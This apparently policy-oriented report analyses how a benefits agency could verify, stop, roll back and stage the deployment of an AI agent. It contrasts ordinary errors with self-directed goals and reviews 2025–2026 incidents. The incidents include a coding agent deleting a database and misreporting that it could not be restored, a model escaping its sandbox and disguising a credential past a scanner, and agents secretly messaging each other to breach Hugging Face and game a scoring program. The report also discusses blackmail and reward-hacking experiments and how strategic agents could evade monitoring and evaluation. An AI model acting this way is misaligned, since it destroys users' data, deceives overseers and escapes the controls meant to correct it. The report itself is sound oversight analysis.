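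To decide whether software can do the reviewing, the agency could give an automated checker the same 60 planted errors and see whether it does better than its staff, or whether the two miss different errors. In Anthropic's study, people blocked only six dangerous commands that the automated check had let through, so a human reviewer would have added little there. But the company says the check does not remove the risk, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

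Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission found a different kind of failure in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In 2023, they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The researchers had already measured the applicants' performance in a sums task or a game about repaying money, and they paid each professional according to the performance of an applicant that professional had chosen.

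Some of the professionals decided alone. Others saw recommendations from a "generic" model, which considered gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" model, which ignored both. The researchers told them which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, and people followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one. The fair model did not remove the nationality bias, because people partly overrode it to suit their own preferences. Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following the model.

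The experiment used simple prediction models that gave advice, not agents that act, and it had no planted errors with a known right answer, so it cannot give the agency a catch rate. But it shows that a reviewer who overrules the machine is not necessarily correcting it. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough. It recommends giving decision-makers clear guidelines and data on their own performance. The agency could easily provide that data by showing each reviewer, once a month, the planted errors she missed.

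An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine proposes testing, for every high-risk use of AI, whether people can use good advice and ignore or correct bad advice. This seems reasonable, given how much the EU's AI Act relies on human oversight. Companies may also be relying on it more. In VentureBeat's survey, the share of respondents at organisations with agents who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. Each month's respondents were a separate group of volunteers, so the rise may be weak evidence about companies in general.

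### Stopping the agent and undoing its changes

A stop drill should start without warning, at an awkward hour, on a full copy of the records system. A tester gives the agent a file of incorrect incomes, then records when somebody notices, when that person reaches someone who has the authority to suspend the agent, when the agent makes its last change, and when the records are correct again.

The agent makes 2,000 changes a day, or about 83 an hour if it works around the clock. In one drill, a clerk might take three hours to notice a problem and another 40 minutes to reach the duty manager, and the agent might stop five minutes after that. By then it would have made about 312 changes. The agency would fail the drill, because it had decided that someone on duty must be able to suspend the agent within 15 minutes, and this took 45 minutes from when the clerk noticed. Meeting the target would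 have prevented only about 40 changes, since the agent had already made 250 before anyone noticed. An alarm on the number of incomes changed per hour would therefore help far more than a faster phone call.

The count also holds only if the agent works at a steady pace. If it processes the day's letters in one hour at night, all 2,000 changes will be in the records before anyone arrives at work. An hourly limit on changes is a simple way to give people time to react.

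The tester then has to make sure that the agent has really stopped. There may be a queue of changes waiting to go through, a second copy of the agent on another server, or a scheduled task that starts it again at midnight. On 16 October 2026, three US government bodies published ten voluntary practices on incidents with advanced agents, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. The bodies recommend drills, ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, and restrictions on mechanisms that could restart its activity later. They wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but deployers can use much of the advice.

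But their definition of an incident is too narrow for the agency. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromise the operator's controls. It excludes actions that follow from a malicious instruction. It would not normally cover a file of wrong incomes either, because the agent would be doing exactly what its owners asked. Claimants lose their money in all these cases, so the agency should drill for all of them.

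Undoing the changes is often harder than stopping the agent. Restoring Friday's backup would also erase everything the clerks have entered since then. The agency needs a record of the old and new value for each change, and a rule for what to do if a clerk has since edited the same entry. Because the drill uses a copy, the tester can compare every restored record with what it should contain. Even one wrong record should count as a failure, because the person it belongs to may not find out for months.

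Correcting a database does not undo every mistake, such as a letter already sent or a payment missed. To test the payment system, the agency can create a fictitious claimant with a real bank account, stop the payment, restart it and see when the money arrives. If the money does not arrive until the next monthly run, the agency fails its own condition that staff must be able to restart a payment within two working days.

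The drill should last long enough for clerks to take over the work, which requires about 24 of them at full volume. An afternoon's drill would show how many still know the job and have working passwords.

### Telling the people affected

After a real fault, the agency would have to tell claimants what had happened, and it can practise that too. The tester knows which 312 records her file affected. She asks the team to list them from the logs, then checks their list against hers. If the team's list has 325 names, of which 300 are right, the team has missed 12 people and would alarm 25 others needlessly. Missing the 12 is the more serious failure, because they would not know they had anything to appeal against.

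The team then drafts the notice and works out where to send it. If the fault was in the addresses, a letter to the address on file will go to the wrong house, so the team also needs the old address or a phone number. Practice notices should not go to real claimants, but a few volunteers who have claimed benefits themselves can read the notice and explain what they think they have to do next. If most of them cannot, it needs rewriting.

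People will also call the agency. If half of the 312 do and each call lasts ten minutes, the calls will take 26 hours in total, and most will probably come on the day the letter arrives. The agency can ask the call centre beforehand whether it has enough staff to answer them, and what the staff would tell a caller who cannot pay the rent.

Finally, the team should send the developer a mock fault report and time the reply. In FedScoop's example, the warning to an outside partner lacked the technical evidence the partner needed to act. The agency's report would have to include at least the version of the agent, the file that caused the problem and a log of a few affected cases, without disclosing claimants' details to anyone not entitled to see them. The agency could count the whole drill as failed if the notices were not ready to send within two days, or whatever limit it had set itself.

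### Readiness reviews in nuclear power and spaceflight

Someone must then use these results to decide whether the agent may start. Other industries have formal reviews for similar decisions. The US Department of Energy's Order 425.1D requires a readiness review before contractors start up many of the department's nuclear facilities, or restart them after certain shutdowns. The contractor must get the facility ready first, because the review is meant only to confirm readiness. Reviewers who are independent of the work then read the documents, interview operators and watch them carry out operations and drills. They separate the findings that the contractor must deal with before start-up from those that can wait.

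The agency could adopt nearly all of this. The rule about getting ready before the review is particularly useful, because a project team that is behind schedule may otherwise use the reviewers to find out what it still has to do.

NASA holds a flight readiness review before a launch, in which the managers responsible for each part of the mission state whether it is ready. This formal process can fail, as it did before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. Their managers dropped the objection after NASA officials challenged it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. A presidential commission found that the people who made the final decision had not known that the company first advised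 against launching. An agency preparing to deploy an AI agent should therefore let any clerk or reviewer object in writing, with reasons, and make sure the objection reaches the official who signs the approval without passing through the project's manager.

Other parts of these reviews do not apply to AI agents. A nuclear facility changes little in the days after an inspection, but a developer can replace a model over a weekend. The agency cannot assemble a team of experts for every update, so it needs tests that are easy enough to repeat, such as the planted errors, and a rule about which tests each kind of change requires. Engineers also have decades of records of how pumps and seals fail, while the agency has no such records for its agent. However, the agency can introduce its agent gradually, starting with a twentieth of its letters, whereas a spacecraft has to be launched whole.

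### Staged release

In a staged release, the agent starts with a small amount of real work and gets more only if it meets conditions that the agency set in advance. The agency also sets conditions for going back. Its plan might look like this:

| Stage | The agent's work | Move on after | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | All letters, with no effect | 30 days without a wrongful stop, and passes in the stop, undo and notification drills | Not applicable |
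| First live stage | 100 changes a day to addresses and incomes | 30 days and a repeat of the stop drill on the live system | There is one grave error, or two near-misses of the same kind |
| Limited service | 1,000 changes each weekday, with clerks deciding every request to stop a payment | 22,000 changes without a wrongful request, and a clerk who has passed her own test | A clerk approves a wrongful request, or no reviewer is available for a day |
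| Full volume | 2,000 changes a day, with clerks still deciding every stop | Not applicable | Any of the above happens, or the developer changes the model without notice |

The first live stage limits the damage an agent can do. If the agent misreads a new form every time, it can harm at most 100 claimants a day instead of 2,000. But the stage covers only 3,000 changes, which is too few to show that grave errors are rare. An agent that made a grave error once in every 10,000 changes would have about a three-in-four chance of completing the stage without making one.

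Grave errors are so rare that the agency needs more frequent events to act on. The practices that the three US bodies published include near-misses, which are events that did not become incidents but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. At the agency, a wrong income figure that a reviewer happened to catch before the next payment run would be a near-miss. Staff will report more near-misses if reporting one doesn't count against them, so the agency should expect reports to rise at first even if near-misses don't become more common.

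The agency should choose the 100 changes at random. If it starts with the easiest letters, success will be weak evidence about the harder ones. Random choice also lets the agency fairly compare the number of complaints and successful appeals among claimants whose letters went to the agent and those whose letters went to clerks. The comparison would catch harm that no check against the rulebook can reveal. Most appeals take months, though, so it should continue long after the stage has ended.

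Huo and colleagues suggest automatic alerts for signs of trouble in the agent's logs, such as unusual sequences of tool use or steps that fail repeatedly. They also advise trying to help the agent recover before undoing its work, for instance by asking it to reflect on its mistake and try again. That is sensible when a database search has failed, but if the agent has entered someone's income wrongly, the agency should suspend it first and investigate afterwards, because it may make the same mistake with the next letter.

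The duty manager should be able to move the agent back a stage without asking the person who promised the savings. Going back is easy in the first live stage, when the clerks still handle 95% of the letters, but it becomes harder as they move to other jobs. The agency should therefore repeat the takeover drill before each stage and before it reassigns any clerks.

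## How these gaps differ from worries about machine self-direction

The benefits agency's staged release protects claimants from an AI agent that makes mistakes. Many people have a different worry, that a machine will pursue its own goals and resist correction. The agency needs to know whether this is a separate danger, because precautions against mistakes may not stop a machine that works against them.

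### What self-direction is

A machine is self-directed if it sets or keeps its own goals, which may conflict with the goals people gave it or simply be separate from them. A goal is something the machine keeps working towards in new ways when someone blocks the old one. Suppose the agency's agent treats missing documents as proof that claims have lapsed, and staff forbid this. If the agent had only learned a bad rule, forbidding it should end the problem. But if the agent starts closing cases by giving claimants too little time to reply, and finds another method each time staff forbid one, it is acting as if closing cases were a goal.

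Choosing a step towards someone else's goal doesn't make an agent self-directed. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons from a Chimp* that an agent working on a coding problem may decide by itself to download a software library. If that were self-direction, nearly every useful agent would be self-directed. However, a machine can be self-directed in pursuing a goal that people gave it. If the agency tells its agent to clear the backlog and later tells it to stop, but the agent secretly carries on, it is pursuing the agency's old goal against the agency's wishes.

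Autonomy is how much people let an agent do without human approval. The program that sends out the agency's monthly payments moves millions of pounds without anyone's approval, but it has no goals of its own. An agent that can only send requests to a clerk has little autonomy, yet it would be self-directed if it left out evidence to pursue its own goals.

Capability doesn't imply self-direction either. An agent that reads handwriting in 12 languages may have no goal beyond processing the next letter. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability from propensity, the tendency to attempt something. A model might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing the right commands, or know the commands and never use them.

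A system is conscious if it has experiences. The agency's clerks are conscious but follow the rulebook all day, whereas a chess program plays only to win without, as far as anyone can tell, experiencing anything. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that the debate over machine consciousness distracts from more urgent problems, because a system that destroys something of value does the same damage whether or not it is conscious. The essay treats whether a conscious machine would deserve rights as an important but separate question.

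### Two tests of the difference

The gaps in verification and readiness would remain even if someone could prove that the agency's agent has no goals of its own. The tax office could still send a file of wrong incomes on a Friday evening, and the agency would still need someone on duty who could switch the agent off. It would also need about 2.2 million clean trials to show that grave errors are rare enough, since that number depends on how often the agent goes wrong, not why. An agent without goals could even behave differently in tests and in use, since smudged type alone can cause that.

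Suppose instead that the agency is fully prepared, with a duty manager, complete backups, enough reviewers, and clerks who can take over the work. A self-directed agent would still be a worry, because these preparations would limit the damage without removing the danger. The agent might behave well through every stage of the release and then misbehave once most of the clerks had moved to other jobs, and staff might have no way to tell beforehand.

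The two problems can therefore occur separately or together. The table shows what might happen at the agency in each case, assuming that clerks approve every stop and that the self-directed agent's goal is to close as many cases as possible.

| | Ready agency | Unready agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Obedient agent** | The file of wrong incomes arrives on Friday. An alarm sounds after 30 minutes and the duty manager suspends the agent 15 minutes later. Staff undo about 60 changes. | Nobody can suspend the agent until Monday. It makes about 4,000 changes, and the system has kept no copy of the old entries. |
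| **Self-directed agent** | The agent sends the wrongful requests that the clerk is most likely to approve. About 25 a year get past her, and appeals eventually expose the pattern. | The agent does the same, but nobody tests the clerk or analyses the appeals, so it continues for years. |

The figure of 25 comes from one kind of wrongful request that the clerk often misses. She misses one wrongful request in 100 on average. Suppose she catches all of them except those that cite two unanswered reminders, and misses a quarter of those because she rarely checks whether the address was right. If four in every 100 honest mistakes are of this kind, an agent that makes 100 honest mistakes a year will get one past her. An agent that deliberately sends 100 requests of this kind will get 25 past her. Her average catch rate was accurate only for mistakes that nobody had selected.

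In this example, the obedient agent in the unready agency does the most damage in a single weekend. An agent with wider permissions could easily reverse that comparison, but readiness reduces the harm from either kind of agent and helps staff find out what happened. If the agency keeps poor logs, investigators may blame a disobedient agent for harm caused by a bad data file, or the other way round.

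### Harm without machine ends

An agent can do serious harm without having goals of its own if it is capable of a damaging action, has permission to take it, and either receives a faulty instruction or encounters a situation nobody foresaw. The example of the Friday evening with the wrong incomes meets these conditions.

Simpler systems have already failed people without any suggestion that the systems had goals of their own. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the company Epic that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis. That input partly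 gave away the answer in the validation data, but in a hospital it isn't available until a doctor already suspects sepsis, which is too late for a warning.

Institutions can also create the danger. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) discusses a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

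Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this kind of cause structural. Structural risk comes from how a technology changes people's incentives, or from how existing incentives affect the way people build and use it. They suggest asking whether the danger would have been much the same if one person had behaved differently. If the agency's manager resigned for promising unrealistic savings, her successor would inherit the same budget and the same shortage of clerks, so the agency would still not be ready.

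A technology can even contribute to harm while working as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still dispute how much this contributed to the First World War. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that the category of structural risk has vague boundaries if it means risks in which structural causes are especially important, since accidents and misuse often have structural causes too. For the agency, the category is mainly useful as a reminder to ask who is under pressure to launch early.

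### How far the argument about obedience goes

Brookings goes further and suggests that obedient AI may be more dangerous than rebellious AI. It compares agents to genies, which grant exactly what someone asked for rather than what they meant. This kind of obedience harms the cleaner with two paydays in one month.

Some of the essay's other examples involve much more than obedience. In the Brookings example, an AI told to maximise a company's profits decides to eliminate regulatory oversight. To do that, it would have to plan over a long period and keep pursuing profit in ways the company's owners never wanted. Pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people who set it is a form of self-direction. The essay also doesn't estimate how likely or how serious each of the two dangers is, which it would need to do to compare them. Its examples support the weaker claim that obedience can be enough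 to cause serious harm.

Brookings also argues that agents learn and adapt after release, "making pre-market testing meaningless", but many agents adapt only by keeping notes, while the underlying model stays the same until the developer updates it. The agency could erase the notes every night, so that the agent starts each day in the state that staff tested and can drift over at most 2,000 changes. If a developer retrained the model continuously on live cases, test results would go out of date much faster, and the agency could reasonably refuse to use it.

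A bad test result would be useful even then. If an agent wrongly stops 50 payments in 1,000 trials, the agency should not deploy it just because it might learn to do better. Brookings itself recommends stress-testing agents before deployment, which would make little sense if the results meant nothing. Its argument does show that a test before release is not enough on its own, so the agency's claim needs an expiry date and its agent needs monitoring.

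The essay also claims that agents make decisions too fast for humans to oversee them. This may be true of automated trading, where exchanges use circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. But the agency decides how fast its own agent works and can limit it to 100 changes an hour. Brookings warns that an agent could learn to cause harm without triggering a circuit breaker. Training could produce this behaviour in an agent with no goals of its own, for example if the agent earned a higher score whenever the circuit breaker wasn't triggered. An agent that avoided triggering it to protect a goal of its own would be a different problem, which the argument about obedience doesn't address.

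### The case for worrying about machine ends

Pierucci and colleagues describe how a system can learn the wrong goal in training even when its designers reward the right behaviour, so people who worry about self-direction do not have to assume that machines will spontaneously rebel. In an experiment with the video game CoinRun, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the program avoided obstacles as competently as before but ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned a different goal from the one its designers intended.

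Pierucci and colleagues add an older argument, known as instrumental convergence. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps its current goals and acquires more resources. A capable system might therefore resist shutdown even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. They cite a review that found strong evidence of systems exploiting badly specified goals and growing evidence of systems learning unintended ones, but no clear example of a current system fully and intentionally seeking power. They suggest that today's systems are probably not sophisticated enough to do so. That may be right, but the lack of a clear example could also mean that the theory is wrong.

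A strategic agent would be especially troublesome because it could spoil the evidence that verification depends on. An ordinary fault doesn't change while testers look for it. If the agent misreads letters with fax headers, the agency can find the fault by adding fax headers to its test letters. But an agent trying to pass would look for some other sign that a letter was a test. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares such an agent to a disloyal employee who passes every security check, and concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect one.

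This conclusion follows from the survey's definition, under which the agent behaves correctly in evaluation and diverges only in use. The agency cannot infer from it how common such agents are. The conclusion is also too sweeping, because evaluators can examine more than behaviour. When Anthropic planted a hidden aim in a model, the three teams that could inspect its internal workings and training data found the aim.

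Supervision designed for honest mistakes may also fail against a strategic agent, though not always. Suppose such an agent makes 100 wrong changes in a year and the reviewer reads a random 5% of all changes. The chance that she sees none of the 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so random review works well against an agent that has to act often. If the agent needs to act only once, for instance to give itself permission to edit the logs, it has a 95% chance of escaping review. The agency should therefore make such an action impossible.

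Some harm could also happen before the agency is involved. Developers use new models as agents on their own code and computers before releasing them, and OpenAI paused internal use of one such model in July 2026 after it misbehaved. A self-directed model could do damage at that stage no matter how well the agency had trained its staff. Preventing this depends on the developer, which is also an institution that uses agents and can be unready in the same ways.

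The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay argues that a dangerous agent would probably not get so far, because organisations give systems important work only after those systems have proved reliable in less important work. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, it would be taken out of use long before anyone gave it control of a factory. This is a good reply to the fear of an over-literal machine, and it supports the agency's staged release. It is weaker against a strategic agent, which would do the less important work well in order to get the more important work. The Uber crash also shows that organisations do not always wait for proof that a system is reliable.

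The essay answers that deception is an engineering problem. Defenders can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on safeguards outside the model. These are real advantages, although the agency cannot examine the internals of a model it rents. The essay calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero. This does not mean the risk is small, and the essay recommends research to find out.

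### What experiments show

The best-known evidence for machine self-direction comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which a model worked as an assistant in a simulated organisation, with a goal such as serving American interests. It read emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Researchers counted how often the model blackmailed him. Pierucci and colleagues report that models from several developers, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often used coercion or deception in such simulations, sometimes while acknowledging that they were breaking the rules.

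Summerfield and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, think studies of this kind support weaker conclusions than people often draw from them. They compare these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers reported that a chimpanzee called Washoe had signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically recorded another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Many of Nim's longer "sentences" could be explained as repeated requests for food.

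Summerfield and colleagues make a similar criticism of the blackmail study. They note that its designers acknowledged that the scenario ruled out other ways of achieving the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The study shows that a model can produce blackmail, but not how often one would do so in a less contrived situation. The model may also have been following instructions or playing a part. They compare it to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster tells the audience little about how he behaves at home.

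Many experiments of this type give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way between recommending two desserts, which nobody would find alarming. Researchers therefore need a control condition that presents the same conflict in a harmless story. Summerfield and colleagues do not dismiss the danger, and they accept some of the evidence. In one study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong opponent. But people had given it the goal of winning, so the result shows that it was willing to cheat rather than that it had a goal of its own.

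Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, separate the conflict from the story around it. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a choice between harming someone and losing its assigned goal. They presented the choice in eight formats, from a single-word answer to a simulated mailbox in which the model had to discover the facts for itself. They then split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

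harmful rate = share of runs with a clear choice × share of those choices that are harmful

Suppose a model blackmails someone in 5% of runs. It may have made a clear choice every time and chosen blackmail in one run in 20, or made a clear choice in only 10% of runs and chosen blackmail in half of those. The second case is much more worrying, because a small change in the task could lead the model to make a clear choice more often. In Jaipersaud and Creager's simulated environments, low rates of harm came mostly from runs without a clear choice, not from refusals. Some of those runs may still show good behaviour, since the category includes referring the problem to a person or finding a safe alternative.

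The format also affected the model's choices. Presenting the scenario as a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse, requiring it to use a tool raised the rate of harmful actions, and requiring it to discover the facts lowered that rate. In the single-word format, the model was more likely to choose harm when it rated the goal as more important, and less likely when it rated the harm as more severe. These two ratings explained over half of the variation in the choices that the researchers had held back for testing. This suggests that the model was weighing the goal against the harm, but the researchers had assigned the goal. The results also come from a single model, so they may not apply to the one the agency rents.

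Another way to look for ends is to ask whether a model's failures are consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose the agency runs two agents many times on the same 100 letters, scoring a wrongful stop as 1 and a correct decision as 0. The first agent is always wrong on ten letters and always right on the rest. The second is wrong a tenth of the time on every letter. Both have an error rate of 10%, but the first has an incoherence of zero. The second has an incoherence of 90%, because on each letter its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09.

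Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time, though one would expect a system with a settled aim of staying switched on to respond more consistently. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

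These results are also evidence against Brookings' claim that all current AI systems are "optimization engines". Hägele and colleagues argue that language models do not naturally pursue an objective and are hard to train to do so reliably. They expect failures on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

But consistency is an imperfect sign that an agent has goals. An agent may misread the same form every time without having any goals, and one whose errors are nearly all random could still have a hidden goal that affects only one decision in a million. Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with clear right answers, where they believe the training objective matched what people wanted. They worry that where the two don't match, consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve. An agent trained to close as many cases as possible would have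 this kind of mismatch.

The experiments show that models will sometimes do harm to achieve a goal that researchers have assigned, and that many of their failures serve no goal. They do not establish that current models have lasting goals of their own, or rule out that future models will. Some of the agency's decisions do not depend on resolving this uncertainty. For example, denying a model any way to send email prevents it from blackmailing someone by email, whether it would do so to pursue a goal or because it is playing a role.

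### Which remedies work against both

The most useful precautions don't depend on the agent's motives. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay recommends giving a system only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and stopping it automatically when it exceeds a safe limit. If the records system blocks every stop a clerk hasn't approved, it will do so whether the agent has misread a letter or is trying to close cases. For these controls to also work against a self-directed agent, the agency has to keep the off switch, logs and permission settings on systems the agent can't change.

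Other remedies help with only one of the problems. The agency can reduce random errors by running the agent three times on a copy of the record and taking the majority answer. If each run is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, this lowers the error rate to 2.8%. Majority voting does not help when the agent is consistently wrong, whether because of a bad rule or a goal of its own. Those two causes also need separate remedies. The agency can help the cleaner by correcting the rule about paydays, but it has to look for a hidden goal in another way, such as by searching the model's internals.

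Pierucci and colleagues propose governing groups of agents with monitoring, rewards and penalties that make obeying the rules each agent's best option. They intend this both for agents with their own goals and for obedient agents that cause harm together, like the colluding pricing agents. Monitoring could also help with ordinary mistakes, but a penalty will not improve an agent that cannot read a faint date.

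Some remedies for one problem make the other worse. If the agency lets its agent see a claimant's full wage history, the agent is more likely to notice that the cleaner was paid twice in one month. But the agent can then see more private information, which a self-directed agent could misuse and a fraudster could try to steal. Governments face a similar choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay argues that restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a dangerous system, but would also concentrate power and make society less resilient to ordinary failures and misuse.

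## What the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Investigators have to work out the cause of a real incident from logs, which usually belong to the company whose agent did the damage. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how far investigators can use such evidence to distinguish a failure of verification, a failure of readiness and an agent pursuing its own goals.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

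In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his own account on social media, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It also wrote that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked.

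Lemkin was relying on a written instruction, and nothing in the software prevented the agent from ignoring it. He noticed the deletion because he was working alongside the agent, and the public heard about it within days because he posted about it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode that let the agent plan but not change anything. Either measure would have protected the data even if the agent ignored its instructions.

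When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model composes such explanations afterwards, and this agent had just been wrong about the backup. The incident can be explained without assuming that the agent had a goal of its own. The lesson for the benefits agency is that staff should never rely on an agent's own report of whether they can undo its changes.

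### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the behaviour that led it to pause its long-running model. In one incident, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack. Under the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, entrants were to submit results to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post there. OpenAI said earlier models had given up at that point. The company soon closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the new method and used it in a series of record-breaking submissions.

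In another incident, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It disclosed this in both its reasoning and its messages to the user, whereas an agent with a secret goal would probably have hidden it. Still, the model persisted in pursuing the goal people had given it, using methods they had not agreed to.

OpenAI was better prepared to handle surprises than to predict them. Only a limited group could use the model, and staff were monitoring it and could withdraw access. Before restoring access, they replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor, including an attempt to log in to other employees' computing resources without good reason. OpenAI did not report what share of the misbehaviour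 the safeguards caught, and it warned that a model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour when a situation is replayed.

OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, several weeks after it had returned the model to use. That same day, its investigators connected the company's agents to a much larger incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), about 700 of its agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July. They obtained some private data. The attack grew out of tests of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI intended the agents to work in separate sandboxes without internet access, but many of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service and to reach the internet.

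OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents combined weaknesses that nobody had known about. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI had also left off the safeguards that customers' agents normally have, to see what the models could do. In a test built after the incident, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The figure is OpenAI's own, but it suggests how much a model's behavior can depend on its setup.

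People inside OpenAI had seen warnings. In late May, one team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents brought down the shared service. Security staff closed one route and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the agents' messages, and testing resumed. The people leading the response did not understand the significance of what the first team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Different teams held the information and the authority to stop the tests, so this was a failure of institutional readiness even if the models were also misaligned.

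Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the attack began and about eight weeks after its staff had first noticed agents exchanging messages.

OpenAI then locked away the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run. The pause lasted two weeks and the larger run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September. ITPro notes that the company later decided not to release its next Astra model, which had gone beyond the scope of its tasks. These decisions show that OpenAI can postpone its own plans even when this sets it back considerably,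 but they don't show that it can stop agents in the middle of an attack. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What the agents were trying to do

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. A month earlier, in July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. According to METR, they had already worked out how to produce the right answers. But from reading a paper about the test, they had concluded that the scoring program would check how they got an answer and reject one obtained in a forbidden way. OpenAI's version of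 the test made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

METR had an AI model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 of them as seeking information about the scoring program or access to it. About 60 joined mainly for this reason, while about 30 mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

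Most of this behavior can be explained without assuming that the agents had any goal beyond the one people had set. Their task was to pass the test, and many of them had no honest way to do it. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their message board. Whoever set the test had in effect specified something impossible, and validation should catch that kind of fault. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced increasingly complex forms of cheating. The program that circled for points in the simulated boat race failed in a similar way, but it could do far less damage.

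Two findings are harder to explain this way. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but nearly all of them continued with it. Some also risked or gave up their own chance of passing so that other agents could learn about the scoring program. An agent that abandons its assigned task to help a group nobody authorised is no longer simply pursuing the goal people gave it.

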